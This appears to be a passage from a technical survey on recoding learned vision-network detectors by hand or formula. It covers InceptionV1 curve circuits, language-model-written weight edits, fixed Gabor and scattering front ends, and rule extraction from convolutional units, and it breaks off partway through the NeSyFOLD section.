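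A small drop doesn't prove that a detector is unimportant either. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that several units may carry the same information, so removing any one of them has little effect. If two units detect the same curve, removing either one may cause no drop, although removing both causes a large one. Kousar and Zia measured this effect for blocks. The drop from removing all the blocks of one type was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Researchers should therefore remove and replace all the members of a family, such as the curve detectors, together.

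Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. A ResNet-20 kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2% with almost none. A classifier therefore doesn't need class-selective units to perform well. But an ordinary network that has learned such units may rely on them, as the ski resort experiment shows, and someone recoding that network has to reproduce what those units do.

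### What a claim of lossless recoding should report

Ordinary test images may not reveal every difference between a detector and its replacement. Bau and colleagues note that networks can perform well while differing in their sensitivity to shapes, textures and small disturbances. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes follow-up experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which more class selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to cause mistakes), while less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances. A hand-written colour rule might match the learned unit in daylight but fail under a yellow lamp. The original network may also lose accuracy on such images, so all three networks need to be tested on them.

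A claim that a recoding loses no accuracy should therefore include:

- which units or layers the researchers replaced, whether they replaced them singly or together, and which parts of the network are still learned;
- whether they retrained anything and, if so, how the network without the detector performs after the same retraining;
- the accuracy of the original, ablated and substituted networks, with the fraction recovered;
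- the value they used for the ablation, preferably with the best constant as a comparison;
- the fidelity of both the substituted and the ablated network;
- accuracy on the classes that depend most on the detector, chosen using separate images;
- the number of test images, an interval from an image-by-image comparison, and the largest loss they decided beforehand to count as none;
- the same figures on shifted images, such as blurred, noisy, grey or recoloured photographs, and drawings.

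## Writing a detector's weights by hand

The curve units of InceptionV1 are the best-known learned detectors that people have rewritten by hand. Chris Olah built a small network whose weights follow the method that he and his colleagues had worked out from InceptionV1, and Nick Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*. The copy has hundreds of units over five layers, according to Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). A small Python program filled in the weights. The program is easier to read than the weights because the method is written out once and the numbers are calculated from it.

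Olah and colleagues call this a "cleanroom reimplementation", a term from software engineering for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without seeing the original code. Olah likewise set his weights without looking at InceptionV1's. Copying the learned weights would have reproduced the curve units perfectly without testing whether anyone understood them. But Olah had drawn many of the first diagrams of the learned weights, so he knew roughly what they looked like. His success shows that the method works when its discoverer applies it, but not that a stranger could rebuild the circuit from the description alone.

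### From stripes to curves

The circuit starts with the Gabor filters in the first layer. A single filter responds to an edge only if the correct side is dark. Training produces many of these filters in pairs, one the negative of the other, and units in the second layer add the two together. The edge kernel in the first section gives x = 3 when the left side is dark and x = −3 when the right side is dark. The sum

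ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

is 3 in both cases, so it detects a vertical edge whichever side is darker. This step involves no new positions. Kernels in the second layer are 1×1, so each unit there only mixes the first layer's responses at a single point.

The Gabor filters feed proto-lines, which are crude detectors for short lines. Proto-lines feed full line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a patch of stripes and make up about a quarter of the units in InceptionV1's third layer. Line detectors arranged along a gentle bend form early curve detectors. The curve units in mixed3b, the fifth layer of the circuit, then combine early curve detectors with line detectors.

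All the steps that assemble larger shapes follow the same rule. The weights are positive along the outline of the larger shape, and at each point the smaller detector that matches the tangent, the outline's direction there, has the largest weights. If an early curve unit is turned slightly away from the later unit, its weights are often larger towards the end of the curve where the two agree better. Early curve units facing the opposite way have negative weights all along the outline.

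The learned weights are messier than this rule. InceptionV1's Gabor filters are less regular than those of later networks, probably because, in this early design, little of the training signal reached the first layers. Filters generated from a formula are cleaner, so a hand-written copy can differ from the original as early as the first layer.

### A curve on a small grid

An invented example shows how the tangent rule turns into weights. Suppose the previous layer detects short strokes in four orientations: vertical (V), horizontal (H), rising to the right (R) and falling to the right (F). Each detector outputs 1 where its stroke is present and 0 elsewhere. The new unit should detect the upper-left quarter of a circle, which runs vertically at the bottom left, bends to the right and ends up horizontal at the top. In this 5×5 kernel, each letter marks the stroke that gets a weight of +1 at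 that position:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | H | H | H |
| 2 | | R | | | |
| 3 | V | | | | |
| 4 | V | | | | |
| 5 | V | | | | |

At the same seven positions, the stroke perpendicular to the marked one gets a weight of −1. All other weights are 0. The unit outputs ReLU(*s* − 4), where *s* is the weighted sum.

| Drawing | s | Output |
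|---|---|---|
| The quarter circle | 7 | 3 |
| The quarter circle with one stroke missing | 6 | 2 |
| A square corner along the left and top edges | 6 | 2 |
| A vertical line along the left edge | 3 | 0 |
| The opposite (lower-right) quarter circle | −2 | 0 |

The square corner gets a fairly high output because both of its arms run along the curve for three positions. The real curve units also responded partially to angles when Cammarata and colleagues tested them with drawings. Subtracting 6 instead of 4 would exclude the corner, but the unit would then also miss any curve with a gap in it. Weights involve a trade-off between these errors whether they are written by hand or learned in training, and the trade-off reached in training need not match anyone's idea of a curve.

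The toy unit is also wrong to give crossing strokes negative weights. Olah and colleagues report that the learned units respond slightly more strongly when there are lines perpendicular to the curve along its boundary. The learned units also respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve have different colours. Someone who wrote the obvious rule would leave out the colour effect and give the perpendicular lines negative weights, since a stroke at right angles to the outline looks like evidence against a curve.

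### Rotated copies of one pattern

Turning the kernel 90 degrees clockwise gives a detector for the upper-right quarter of a circle, as long as the strokes turn too, so that V becomes H, H becomes V and R becomes F. Four curve units that take input from four kinds of stroke on a 5×5 grid have 4 × 4 × 25 = 400 weights. One table with seven letters and the rules for negative weights and for turning determine all 400.

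When the image rotates, the response moves from one unit in the family to the next, whose weights are a rotated version of the first unit's. Researchers call this property rotational equivariance. InceptionV1 had to learn it from photographs, because the network's convolutional design repeats each kernel at every position but not at every angle.

The symmetry is the main reason a person could rewrite a circuit of around 50,000 parameters. It reduces what they have to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters. For illustration, suppose that an earlier family and a later one each have a unit for every 15 degrees, or 24 units. Connecting every earlier unit to every later one takes 24 × 24 = 576 grids of weights. If the weights are perfectly equivariant, grids with the same angle between their two units are rotated copies of each other, so only 24 are different.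 The grid for +15 degrees is also the mirror image of the grid for −15 degrees, and the same holds for other angles, so only the 13 differences from 0 to 180 degrees need separate study, which is about 44 times fewer grids.

Real families follow the pattern less exactly. They have different numbers of units, and rotating a square grid by 36 degrees moves most weights to points between grid positions, so a program has to spread each weight over several neighbouring positions. The learned copies also have small differences that a single pattern doesn't capture, and according to Fel and colleagues, the network represents orientation continuously rather than in separate steps.

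### What the comparison measured

*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-written units with the learned ones by showing both the same drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-written units "approximate the natural ones". Olah and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. Both claims are about how the curve units respond, and neither includes a measurement of a network's accuracy on ImageNet.

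Drawn curves are also the easiest test for a copy built from clean lines. The hand-written circuit is not as robust as the original to colours and textures, which are common in photographs. In a made-up example, a red disc with pixel values (200, 0, 0) lies on a green background of (0, 200, 0). The average of the three values is about 67 on both sides of the boundary, so an edge filter that uses only this average gives 0 all along it. A curve detector built entirely on such filters would miss the disc, though a person with normal colour vision would see it. InceptionV1 also has colour-contrast units in its first layer, which can detect the boundary.

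Neel Nanda makes a stronger claim about performance in *200 COP in MI*, a secondary source that lists open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks. He writes that the researchers inserted the hand-coded units and could "(mostly) recover the original performance". He gives no figure, and he could mean either InceptionV1's accuracy or how well the new units detect curves. Nanda also warns that he specialises in language models and that his section on image models may contain errors.

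The researchers' own evidence therefore supports the claim that hand-written units can respond to drawn curves much as learned ones do. The claim that these units preserve the classifier's accuracy rests on Nanda's remark, and Nanda gives no figures for calculating what fraction of the accuracy they recover.

Inserting the units is also hard. The curve units belong to a branch of mixed3b that first uses 1×1 kernels to combine the incoming maps into far fewer mixtures, then applies 5×5 kernels to those mixtures. The grids that Olah and colleagues show come from multiplying the two steps together, which ignores a ReLU between them. A person can write a new grid for every pair of units, but the network can only use grids built from its few mixtures. Changing the mixtures would also affect every other unit in the branch. One can avoid this by running the hand-written circuit separately and overwriting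 the curve units' activation maps with its output, rescaled to suit the next layer.

In an experiment described in Olah's talk, researchers removed InceptionV1's detector for right-facing heads with necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right. This confirms a specific prediction about what the unit does for the classifier. The experiment didn't test whether a hand-written replacement would restore the correct labels.

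### Adding colour and coding other circuits

Nanda lists the gaps in the curve experiment as open problems. He asks how well people can hand-code curve detectors if they include colour, and how much of the original performance this would recover. The second question suggests he didn't consider "mostly" a final answer. He also asks whether people can hand-code any other circuits, and recommends starting with other units in the early layers.

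InceptionV1 has plenty of candidates for handwritten weights. According to Olah, by 2020 the group had examined thousands of its roughly 10,000 units and believed it understood about 3,000 quite well, including about 80% of the units in the early layers. High-low frequency detectors and the "black and white" detector would be natural next choices, because their circuits already have short descriptions. Dog-head detectors would be much harder, because a program would first have to build detectors for the eyes, snouts and fur that the network combines.

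A third problem on Nanda's list is to test the claimed curve algorithm with causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. Researchers state which parts of a network's activity matter for a result, replace the activity that shouldn't matter with activity from other inputs, and check whether the result stays the same. Nanda expects this to take a lot of conceptual work for images, because it's difficult to create photographs that differ in exactly one respect. Changing a curve's orientation in a photograph, for instance, usually changes the texture and shading around it too.

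Colour looks as if it should be the easiest thing to code, since a pixel already consists of amounts of red, green and blue. Take this invented rule for red:

redness = R − (G + B)/2

A pixel counts as red if its redness exceeds 100. This rule is a complete hand-written unit. It applies a 1×1 kernel with weights 1, −0.5 and −0.5, subtracts 100, and then applies a ReLU. The last column of the table divides redness by R.

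| Pixel | R, G, B | Redness | Passes 100? | Redness / R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200, 40, 40 | 160 | yes | 0.80 |
| Red in shadow | 80, 15, 15 | 65 | no | 0.81 |
| Orange | 255, 165, 0 | 172.5 | yes | 0.68 |
| Brick red | 180, 70, 60 | 115 | yes | 0.64 |

The rule rejects a red object in shadow and accepts an orange. Raising the threshold to exclude orange would also exclude ordinary red, because orange scores higher than red does. Lowering it to include the shadowed red would accept even more oranges.

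Dividing by R removes most of the effect of shadow. Requiring a ratio above 0.75 classifies the first three colours correctly, and a unit can compute this condition without dividing, using weights of 0.25, −0.5 and −0.5 and no threshold. However, the condition wrongly rejects brick red, and any cut-off low enough to accept brick red would also accept orange, which has a higher ratio. The rule therefore needs a second condition, such as requiring G − B to be below 50. With that condition and the ratio cut-off lowered to 0.6, the rule classifies all four pixels correctly.

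The rule needed two repairs to handle just four pixels, and ImageNet's training photographs contain billions. Some mistakes can't be repaired in any rule that considers one pixel at a time. For example, white paper under a red lamp may have exactly the same values as red paint in daylight, (200, 40, 40), so such a rule can't tell them apart. A learned unit can use the surrounding area, although it may not always use it well. A hand-written rule can do the same, but it needs more weights and conditions, and gradually loses the brevity that made it attractive.

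### Detectors that a language model wrote

Writing and testing all these conditions takes people a long time, and since 2026 language models have done some of this work. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that directly change a trained network's weights. A program can read the weights, run images through the network and calculate new values, but in the main experiments it can't train the network by gradient descent. The edited network has the same architecture as the original and runs without the language model.

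One of their test networks was a ResNet-18 that labels 69.70% of their ImageNet test images correctly. They wanted to improve its accuracy on two kinds of damaged photograph, those with random noise added to the pixels and those with reduced contrast. For each kind, the language model received 64 damaged and 64 clean photographs, labelled as such. It could then have up to eight versions checked on 4,000 damaged and 4,000 clean images. The researchers accepted only versions with a net loss of at most 20 correct answers on the clean images. They ran two independent sessions for each kind of damage.

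Both contrast programs estimate from the pixels how far the contrast has dropped. They then rewrite the two least-used units in each of several blocks of layers as gates. These gates open when the activity looks like that of a low-contrast image, and add a correction that roughly reverses the effect of the low contrast. One of the noise programs also uses an explicit detector, which switches on a correction in eight convolutional layers. The other calculates the average change that noise causes and builds a permanent correction into the weights, without using a detector.

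Li and colleagues give a formula for such a gate in a small vision transformer, which they edited in the same way. With the smooth function in their version replaced by a ReLU, it reads

g = ReLU(k(s − t)) − ReLU(k(s − t) − K)

Here *s* measures how far the activity has moved in the direction typical of noise, *t* is the point at which the gate starts to open, *k* sets how quickly it opens, and *K* is its maximum. With invented values of t = 3, k = 2 and K = 4, the gate is 0 at s = 2, rises to 2 at s = 4, and stays at 4 from s = 5 upward. The network subtracts a fixed correction scaled by *g*, so clean images pass through almost unchanged.

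The researchers tested this explanation in the transformer. The first gate opened on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Removing all three gates the program had written returned the network to its original accuracy, and forcing them to stay open lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.03 points. A version of the first gate in two randomly chosen units worked equally well, so the choice of units hardly mattered. The researchers didn't run such tests on the ImageNet network, so the descriptions of the programs there are based on their code and the hypotheses stated with them.

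The results for the ResNet-18, in percentage points, were:

| Program | Damaged images | Clean test images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, session 1 (no detector) | +10.72 | −0.25 | −0.37 |
| Noise, session 2 | +18.02 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Contrast, session 1 | +9.31 | −0.47 | −0.89 |
| Contrast, session 2 | +14.48 | −0.22 | −0.34 |

The gains are substantial, but most of the lost accuracy was not recovered. Li and colleagues required each program to recover at least 15% of the accuracy lost to the damage, a threshold they give as 7.0 points for noise and 8.5 for contrast. The damage must therefore have lowered accuracy by about 47 points for noise and 57 for contrast, and the programs recovered between 16% and 39% of that loss.

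ImageNetV2 is a separate set of 10,000 clean photographs that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's procedure. The programs lower accuracy on it by between 0.34 and 0.89 points. The 95% intervals extend up to 0.43 points in either direction, so the smallest loss could be chance but the largest almost certainly isn't. Li and colleagues say the programs preserve clean accuracy, by which they mean a loss of at most 1 point. That loss may be acceptable for a network that often has to classify poor photographs. But it would be far too loose a standard for recoding, because removing a single learned detector often lowers accuracy by less than that.

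The code suggests why the first contrast program loses more accuracy than the second. Its gates begin to open at a level that a quarter of the positions in clean images exceed, so many undamaged images receive part of a correction they don't need. The second program's gates open only above a level that 0.5% of clean positions reach. The first program also lowered accuracy on noisy images by 3.36 points, which a test on only clean and low-contrast images would have missed.

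Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts existing weights by gradient descent, did worse under the same conditions. Each method's score was its change on clean images plus its gain on damaged ones. The best of eight fine-tuning methods scored 8.67 points for noise and 3.38 for contrast, while the programs scored at least 10.47 and 8.84. The conditions favour methods that need few examples. With 2,000 images of each kind, fine-tuning scored 20.53 and 30.60 points on a smaller test set, but its losses on clean images exceeded the limit.

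These programs add new detectors rather than recoding learned ones. The contrast programs overwrite units that the network hardly used, so the small loss of accuracy on clean images doesn't show that a rule could replace a unit on which many labels depend. In a related experiment closer to what Olah did, Takehi and colleagues had a language model write small networks starting from weights of zero, according to Li and colleagues.

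*WeightCode* suggests that a hand-written detector needs to be fitted to the particular network it is inserted into. In one control, the language model received the vision transformer's code, the example images and the usual checks, but couldn't see any weights or outputs. Its noise program gained 10.78 points, compared with 31.75 when the language model could inspect the network. Copying an edit unchanged into independently trained transformers of the same design produced almost no gain, but rerunning the original program on each one, so that it measured that network and calculated new weights, preserved 83% to 110% of the gain on average. A clean-room curve detector for InceptionV1 would probably need a similar step, in which a program measures how strongly the surrounding units fire and scales the hand-written weights to match.

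## Replacing learned early filters with fixed formulas

With a fixed front end, researchers set the early filters by formula and then train the remaining layers to suit them, whereas a hand-written detector has to suit a network that is already trained.

### The Gabor function

The hand-written curve circuit starts from Gabor filters, and so do many fixed front ends. A Gabor function multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped window:

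g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + ψ)

u = x cos θ + y sin θ

v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Here *x* and *y* are the position in the kernel, measured from its centre. The angle θ sets the direction across the stripes, and the wavelength λ is the distance between neighbouring bright stripes. The size of the window depends on σ. If γ is below 1, the window is longer along the stripes than across them. The phase ψ shifts the stripes relative to the window. At ψ = 0 a bright stripe lies in the centre and the filter detects bars, while at ψ = 90° the centre falls between a bright and a dark stripe and the filter detects edges.

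With θ = 0, λ = 4, σ = 1.7, γ = 1 and ψ = 0, the formula gives this 5×5 kernel:

| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| y = 1 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | −0.42 |
| y = 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| y = −1 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | −0.42 |
| y = −2 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |

A vertical bar one pixel wide, with value 1 on a background of 0, covers the middle column. The response is 0.50 + 0.84 + 1 + 0.84 + 0.50 = 3.68. If the bar is turned by 90 degrees, it covers the middle row and the response is −0.50 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 0.50 = 0. Setting θ to 90 degrees would swap the two results.

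This filter is sensitive to position. If the vertical bar moves one pixel to the side, the response drops to 0, and at two pixels it is −1.84, which a ReLU turns into 0. Adding a second filter with ψ = 90 degrees and summing the squares of the two responses fixes this. The sum is 13.5 for the centred bar, 9.6 one pixel away and 3.4 two pixels away, so the pair detects a vertical bar anywhere in the window.

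### Scattering networks

The scattering network of Oyallon and colleagues is built on such pairs. Its filters are Morlet wavelets, which resemble Gabor filters but have weights that sum to exactly zero. For each scale *j* and angle θ, the network takes the square root of the summed squares, written |x ⋆ ψ|, and averages it over a window about 2^J pixels wide:

S₁ = average of |x ⋆ ψ(j₁, θ₁)|

Averaging makes the result stable when a pattern shifts slightly, but it blurs away detail. To recover some of that detail, the network applies the wavelets a second time before averaging:

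S₂ = average of | |x ⋆ ψ(j₁, θ₁)| ⋆ ψ(j₂, θ₂) |

It keeps only the combinations where the second scale is coarser than the first, because the others carry almost no signal. With *J* scales and *L* angles, each colour channel gives 1 + JL + J(J − 1)L²/2 maps, including a plain average of the image. Three scales and eight angles give 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 maps per channel, or 651 across the three channels, all computed from the formulas.

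The idea already had some support. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, a 2013 paper, reported that two unlearned scattering layers did about as well on the Caltech image collections as two layers that had learned from ImageNet. Oyallon and colleagues went on to train modern networks behind the formulas:

| Training data | Scattering front end | Fully learned network | Difference (points) |
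|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.7% | 68.9% | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 images | 93.1% | 95.7% | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 62.0% | 60.0% | +2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 54.7% | 46.5% | +8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 38.9% | 34.7% | +4.2 |

On ImageNet, the hybrid had ten learned layers and the comparison network, ResNet-18, had 18. Both used the same training settings. Their accuracies differed by 0.2 points, which is no larger than the sampling error of a single accuracy figure on 50,000 images. But the formulas reduced only the number of learned layers, since the hybrid had 12.8 million learned parameters and ResNet-18 had 11.7 million. ResNet-18 was also a modest baseline, as a 200-layer ResNet reached 78.3%.

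The CIFAR-10 results suggest that fixed filters help when training examples are few, because a network then has trouble learning good filters itself. With the full training set, the fully learned network did better, although Oyallon and colleagues point out that other researchers had spent years tuning the training settings for such networks. Five years later, *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still described a significant gap between hybrids and fully trained networks.

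Fixed filters can make the first learned layer easier to read, because each of its inputs has a known scale and angle. Oyallon and colleagues used this in a simpler hybrid that matched AlexNet on ImageNet (57.0% against 56.9%). They rewrote that layer's weights as sums of waves over the angle and set 80% of the resulting coefficients to zero. Without retraining, accuracy fell by about 2 points. Most of what remained varied slowly with the angle, so the layer had learned to partly ignore local rotations.

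### Models of the visual cortex

VOneNets take their formulas from neuroscience. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first block of a ResNet-50 with a model of V1, the primary visual cortex. The model has 512 channels of Gabor filters, each reading only one of the three colours. Half of the channels imitate "simple cells" and pass through a ReLU, while the other half imitate "complex cells" and use the sum of squares described above. The model then adds random noise to each output, during both training and testing, with a variance equal to that output. A learned 1×1 layer compresses the 512 maps for the rest of the ResNet, which is trained as usual.

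On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this network reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for a ResNet-50 that learned all its layers. Dapello and colleagues also trained versions that each changed one part of the front end, and these help explain the 3.9-point gap. Removing the noise raised accuracy by 2.6 points, so the fixed filters seem to account for only about 1.3 points of the gap. Removing the filters with the finest stripes lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, instead of following the measured distributions, lowered it by only 0.5. For clean photographs, a good spread of Gabor filters was apparently enough, and copying the statistics of real neurons added little.

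The design was meant to improve robustness. Under weak adversarial attacks, its accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary network. On images with common kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, the gain was only 1.2 points.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, put another fixed stage in front of the V1 model. It imitates the retina and the relay station between the eyes and the cortex. Its filters subtract a wide bell from a narrow one:

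w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − k · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²)

The centre has radius r_c, the surround has radius r_s, and *k* sets the strength of the surround. If the centre takes its input from red and the surround from green, the formula is an explicit colour-contrast filter. For example, suppose r_c = 1, r_s = 3 and k = 1/9. The total weight of a bell is π times its squared radius, so the centre's weights add up to π and the surround's to (1/9) · 9π = π. Over a large, even patch the response is π(R − G), which is 0 for white or grey, about 3.14 for pure red and −3.14 for pure green. But a small white spot also excites the filter, because it covers more of the centre's weight than of the surround's, so even this short formula mixes colour and brightness.

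On clean ImageNet photographs, the fully learned ResNet-50 reached 75.4% accuracy, an updated VOneNet 72.9%, and the network with both fixed stages 70.4%. Each fixed stage lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. As before, part of the loss came from the noise, and removing it from the new stage raised accuracy to 72.6%.

Piper and colleagues also retrained the network without the colour-contrast filters, leaving one brightness filter in the new stage. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 60.7%. The earlier test of VGG-M on grey photographs left open how well a network trained without colour would perform, and this result suggests it would perform rather badly. Some of the 9.8-point drop may reflect lost detail, since the colour filters could also be finer than the brightness filter. Removing the whole Gabor stage, by contrast, raised accuracy to 71.6%. The learned layers can presumably form their own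 edge detectors, but they can't recover colour differences that the front end has removed.

### Sixteen edge filters in every layer

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, went beyond the early layers. Their PFNet18 is a ResNet-18 in which every kernel larger than 1×1 comes from a list of 16 fixed 3×3 edge filters. Training adjusts only the 1×1 layers, which mix the filters' outputs, and the final classification layer. This leaves 1.46 million learned parameters instead of 11.23 million. Linse and colleagues trained both networks from scratch, five times on each dataset:

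| Dataset | Training images | PFNet18 | ResNet-18 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (mixed objects) | 2,020 | 65.6% | 57.2% | +8.4 |
| Flowers102 | 2,040 | 80.7% | 73.4% | +7.3 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 5,994 | 53.0% | 58.5% | −5.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5% | 73.3% | +2.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 77.1% | 77.9% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.2% | 94.3% | −2.2 |

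The two large gains are on the two smallest training sets, much as with scattering. Linse and colleagues did not test the network on ImageNet.

The flower result also depends on a blurring step unrelated to edges. Some connections in the network skip every second position, so they can miss thin lines. PFNet18 blurs its maps before this step. Without the blur, it scored 72.4% on the flowers, slightly below ResNet-18. Adding the same blur to ResNet-18 raised its score to 74.4%, so the fixed filters add about 6.3 points when both networks use the blur.

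To test whether the choice of filters mattered, Linse and colleagues replaced the 16 edge filters with 16 random ones, which they also kept fixed. Accuracy on the flowers fell to 74.0%, which is as good as the ordinary ResNet-18. When training started from the edge filters and could adjust them, accuracy was 80.1%, no better than keeping them fixed.

*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) similarly found that other ResNets with frozen random spatial filters and learned 1×1 layers performed nearly as well as fully learned ones, while those with learned spatial filters and frozen 1×1 layers did far worse. The paper adds that some arbitrary fixed filters are inadequate. Still, most of the useful learning seems to be in how a network combines its filters.

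### Fixed filters and the detectors of a trained network

These networks all show that a classifier can do well on top of explicit edge and colour-contrast filters. They don't show that a formula could replace the filters in an already trained network, because their later layers were trained on the formula's output. Suppose a trained layer signals vertical edges in channel 1 and horizontal edges in channel 2, and a formula supplies them the other way round. Layers trained on the formula's output would learn the swapped order, but the later layers of the original network would process vertical edges as horizontal ones and vice versa.

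The experiment with random filters shows the same thing on real data. The network built on 16 random kernels was just as accurate, even though those kernels don't explain what ResNet-18 computes.

The learned 1×1 layers can even rebuild filters that the formula seems to have ruled out. The 16 edge kernels span eight dimensions, which is every possible 3×3 kernel whose weights sum to zero. A weighted sum of their outputs can thus equal the output of any such kernel. The ReLU in between gets in the way, but a filter and its negative can cancel it:

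ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes networks designed along these lines, with five fixed filters and their negatives at each stage. These fixed filters are explicit, but the network still learns which filters to make from them.

A more recent design starts from filters that a network really learned. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, worked with ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network whose blocks apply one 7×7 kernel to each channel separately. Earlier work had found that just eight kernels could stand in for the thousands in this network with little loss. Lindeberg and colleagues wrote a formula for each of the eight. One is a simple blur, one sharpens the image, and the other six blur it and then subtract neighbouring values, for example

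(h(m + 1, n) − h(m − 1, n)) / 2

where *h* is the blurring kernel and *m* and *n* are the column and row. With the eight formulas frozen in place, the network reached 82.54% on ImageNet, 0.25 points below the original. The formulas cover the spatial filters in all the blocks, but not the separate layer at the start that turns small patches of pixels into channels.

Lindeberg and colleagues also tried the idealised filters without fine-tuning the rest of the network, which is much closer to a true substitution. Accuracy fell by 17 to 22 points, to between 61.0% and 65.7%. If removing every spatial filter would leave the network guessing among 1,000 labels, the formulas recovered roughly 74% to 79% of the accuracy lost. Nearly all of the remaining loss disappears once the other layers can adjust, so the figure of 0.25 points is weak evidence of how well the formulas match the learned filters.

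Accuracy also depended on how the researchers fitted the formulas. They got the best results by matching how widely each filter's weights spread out from the centre. Minimising the numerical difference between the formula's weights and the learned ones worked less well.

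## Turning the classifier's decision into if-then rules over its detectors

Rule extraction replaces the last layers of a classifier, which turn the activity of a few hundred units into a label, whereas fixed front ends replace the layers nearest the pixels. Researchers keep the trained classifier up to a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and fit if-then rules to the units in that layer.

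### From activation maps to a rule

Researchers first run the training images through the network. They reduce each unit's activation map to one number per image, such as the sum of all its values, and set a threshold for each unit. A unit counts as on for an image if its number exceeds the threshold, and off otherwise. This gives a table with one row per image and one column per unit. A rule-learning program searches the table for conditions that separate the classes, and a person or another program names the units in the rules. To classify a new image, the system determines which units are on in the same way and assigns the label from the rule whose conditions hold.

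Here is an invented example with six photographs and three units. Each number is a unit's total activity over its map, and each unit's threshold is its average total over the six photographs.

| Image | Trees | Walls | Cars | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (on) | 1 (off) | 2 (off) | forest road |
| 2 | 8 (on) | 0 (off) | 8 (on) | forest road |
| 3 | 7 (on) | 2 (off) | 1 (off) | forest road |
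| 4 | 6 (on) | 12 (on) | 3 (off) | street |
| 5 | 0 (off) | 2 (off) | 9 (on) | street |
| 6 | 0 (off) | 1 (off) | 7 (on) | street |
| Threshold | 5 | 3 | 5 | |

The program looks for a condition that covers the forest roads and as few streets as possible. "Trees on" covers all three forest roads and one street. "Walls off" also covers the three forest roads, but with two streets, and "cars off" misses a forest road. So the program adopts "trees" as its general rule, which leaves image 4 wrong. It then searches for a condition that holds for image 4 but not for the forest roads, and finds "walls". The finished rules are:

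- forest road, if trees and not exception 1
- exception 1, if walls
- street, otherwise

The rules label all six photographs correctly. They never use the cars unit, so nobody has to work out what it detects. In longer rule sets, an exception can have its own exceptions.

### ERIC on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on five kinds of road scene: desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. For each of the ten possible combinations of three scene types, they trained a separate VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, from scratch. They extracted rules from each of the last six convolutional layers using decision trees up to five levels deep. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf becomes a rule. A tidying step then merges rules that differ only in one irrelevant condition, so "if A and B, then street" and "if A and not B, then street" become "if A, then street".

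The rules were most accurate when they were extracted from the last layer with the deepest trees. With those settings, the ten networks averaged 87.9% accuracy on the test images and the rules averaged 78.3%. Townsend and colleagues describe the loss as 10%, by which they mean percentage points, since their results average to a drop of 9.9 points on the validation images and 9.5 on the test images. The loss is about 11% of the networks' own accuracy. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the rules kept roughly (78.3 − 33.3) / (87.9 − 33.3), or 82%, of the networks' improvement over guessing.

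The loss in accuracy varied widely between sets of classes. The rules were only 0.1 points less accurate than the network for desert road, forest road and highway, but 21.3 points less accurate for driveway, forest road and street. A typical rule set had 33 rules with 178 conditions in total and used 46 of the layer's 512 units.

The rules scored 80.6% on their training images, almost as low as on new ones, while the networks scored 97.9% on those same training images. Overfitting therefore doesn't explain the loss, since the rules couldn't reproduce the networks' decisions even on the images used to fit them. Deeper trees and units from later layers both helped, but deeper trees also meant longer rule sets.

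Some of the rules look odd because the network only had to tell deserts, forests and streets apart. One rule gives "street" for any photograph with a crowd and no grass, which would be a poor general definition but is almost enough to identify a street among these three classes. Both the rules and the network classified one forest photograph as a street because it contained people and no grass. A shared mistake like this is better evidence that a rule follows the network than a shared correct answer, which the two could have reached in different ways.

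### NeSyFOLD and rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replaced the decision tree with a program that learns general rules and exceptions, as in the forest example. They also changed the threshold. For each unit, they take the square root of the sum of the squared values in its map, and count the unit as on if this exceeds

θ = 0.6 × (mean over the training images) + 0.7 × (standard deviation)

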